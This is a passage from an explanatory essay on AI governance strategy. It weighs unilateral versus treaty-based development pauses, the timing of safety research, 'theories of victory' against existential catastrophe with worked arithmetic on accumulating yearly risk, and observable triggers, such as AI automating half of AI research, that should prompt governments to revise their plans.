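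Opponents of a pause reply that a rival who ignored it might lock in its own values. They also doubt that researchers can learn to align a superintelligence by studying much weaker systems, and they object that people would die waiting for cures. Some share Davidson's worry that computing power would pile up until the pause ended. An authority strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might also be hard to remove.

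The value of a pause depends on whether other countries join it and can verify compliance. If the rival's chance of going first is 50 percent when one country pauses alone and 15 percent under a treaty with inspections, waiting is worth 0 in the first case and 31.5 in the second. Someone could therefore sensibly oppose a pause by one country and support a joint one. The rival faces the same calculation, so each country has a reason to hurry if it expects the other to hurry, even though both would rather wait if they could trust each other. Inspections are valuable because they can make that trust reasonable.

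People who want a pause also disagree about when to have it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a fixed period of extra safety research that developers can schedule earlier or later. Early research protects people for longer, but may be out of date by the time more advanced systems arrive. If developers wait, stronger AI can help with the research, but people have less protection in the meantime, and the pause itself may be more dangerous with such systems around. An early pause is best if research is equally productive at any time and never goes out of date. A later one is better only if stronger AI makes the research more productive and the early findings would have lost their value. The delay in *AI 2040* partly relies on this, since much of its alignment research happens only once AI is as capable as the best human experts.

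### Theories of victory

Waiting is useful only if people have some idea of what they will do with the time. A theory of victory is an account of how humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. For example, alignment might turn out to be easy, or governments might agree on strong international regulation. Convergence Analysis thinks such accounts may be more useful than lists of threats for judging strategies, because it is easier to plan for one outcome than against many. It has found much less published work on theories of victory than on threats.

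A theory of victory should be plausible and useful for deciding what to do. "Alignment turns out to be easy" doesn't help with that decision, because nobody can make it true. Convergence Analysis adds that a theory should be sustainable, meaning that the risk keeps falling instead of settling at a constant low level.

A constant yearly risk accumulates over time. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 percent, which leaves about a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. Over 500 years, that chance is more than 99 percent. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1 percent and falls by a twentieth of its value each year, the total risk never exceeds about 18 percent, however long the period.

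The 63 percent figure assumes that the yearly risk is 1 percent. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2 percent has the same average estimate, but should put the chance of catastrophe over the century at only about 43 percent, because there is an even chance that there is no danger at all.

A treaty that keeps the risk at 1 percent a year may seem successful to the people who sign it, but the risk accumulates, so the treaty would probably fail within a century. Convergence Analysis accepts that a sustainable plan may be too difficult at first. People could then use an easier plan to gain time, as long as they use that time to work on a better one.

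### Triggers for changing plans

A government that waits also needs to know when to stop waiting. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans. They give two examples:

- AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks, without human help.
- AI systems have substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research.

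If either happened, planners would have to revise scenarios that assume advanced AI is a long way off.

Different policies should respond to different evidence. Sarma's team wants security measures to respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a concern before any company sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses and wages, but governments have to build the delivery system years ahead. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and starting is expensive.

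The research trigger is hard to measure. If AI writes 90 percent of a laboratory's code but people choose every experiment, it isn't obvious whether AI has automated more than half of the research. The companies have the best data, but they may not want to share it with competitors or regulators. Sarma and colleagues recommend standard measures of automation. They also recommend more frequent checks, because an annual review could be too slow if progress is fast.

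They also warn against letting these events trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of them. It is hard to know in advance what a milestone will mean or how best to respond. But if no response is required, busy officials can ignore the event. A law could require a regulator to publish a decision, with reasons, within 30 days of the event, without specifying what the decision must be.

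The trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for preparation. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. If AI became dangerous six months after it had automated half of AI research, a government that started work at the halfway mark would be at least six months too late. To be ready in time, it would have to start on weaker evidence, when AI had automated perhaps a fifth of the research, and accept that it might never use the technology.
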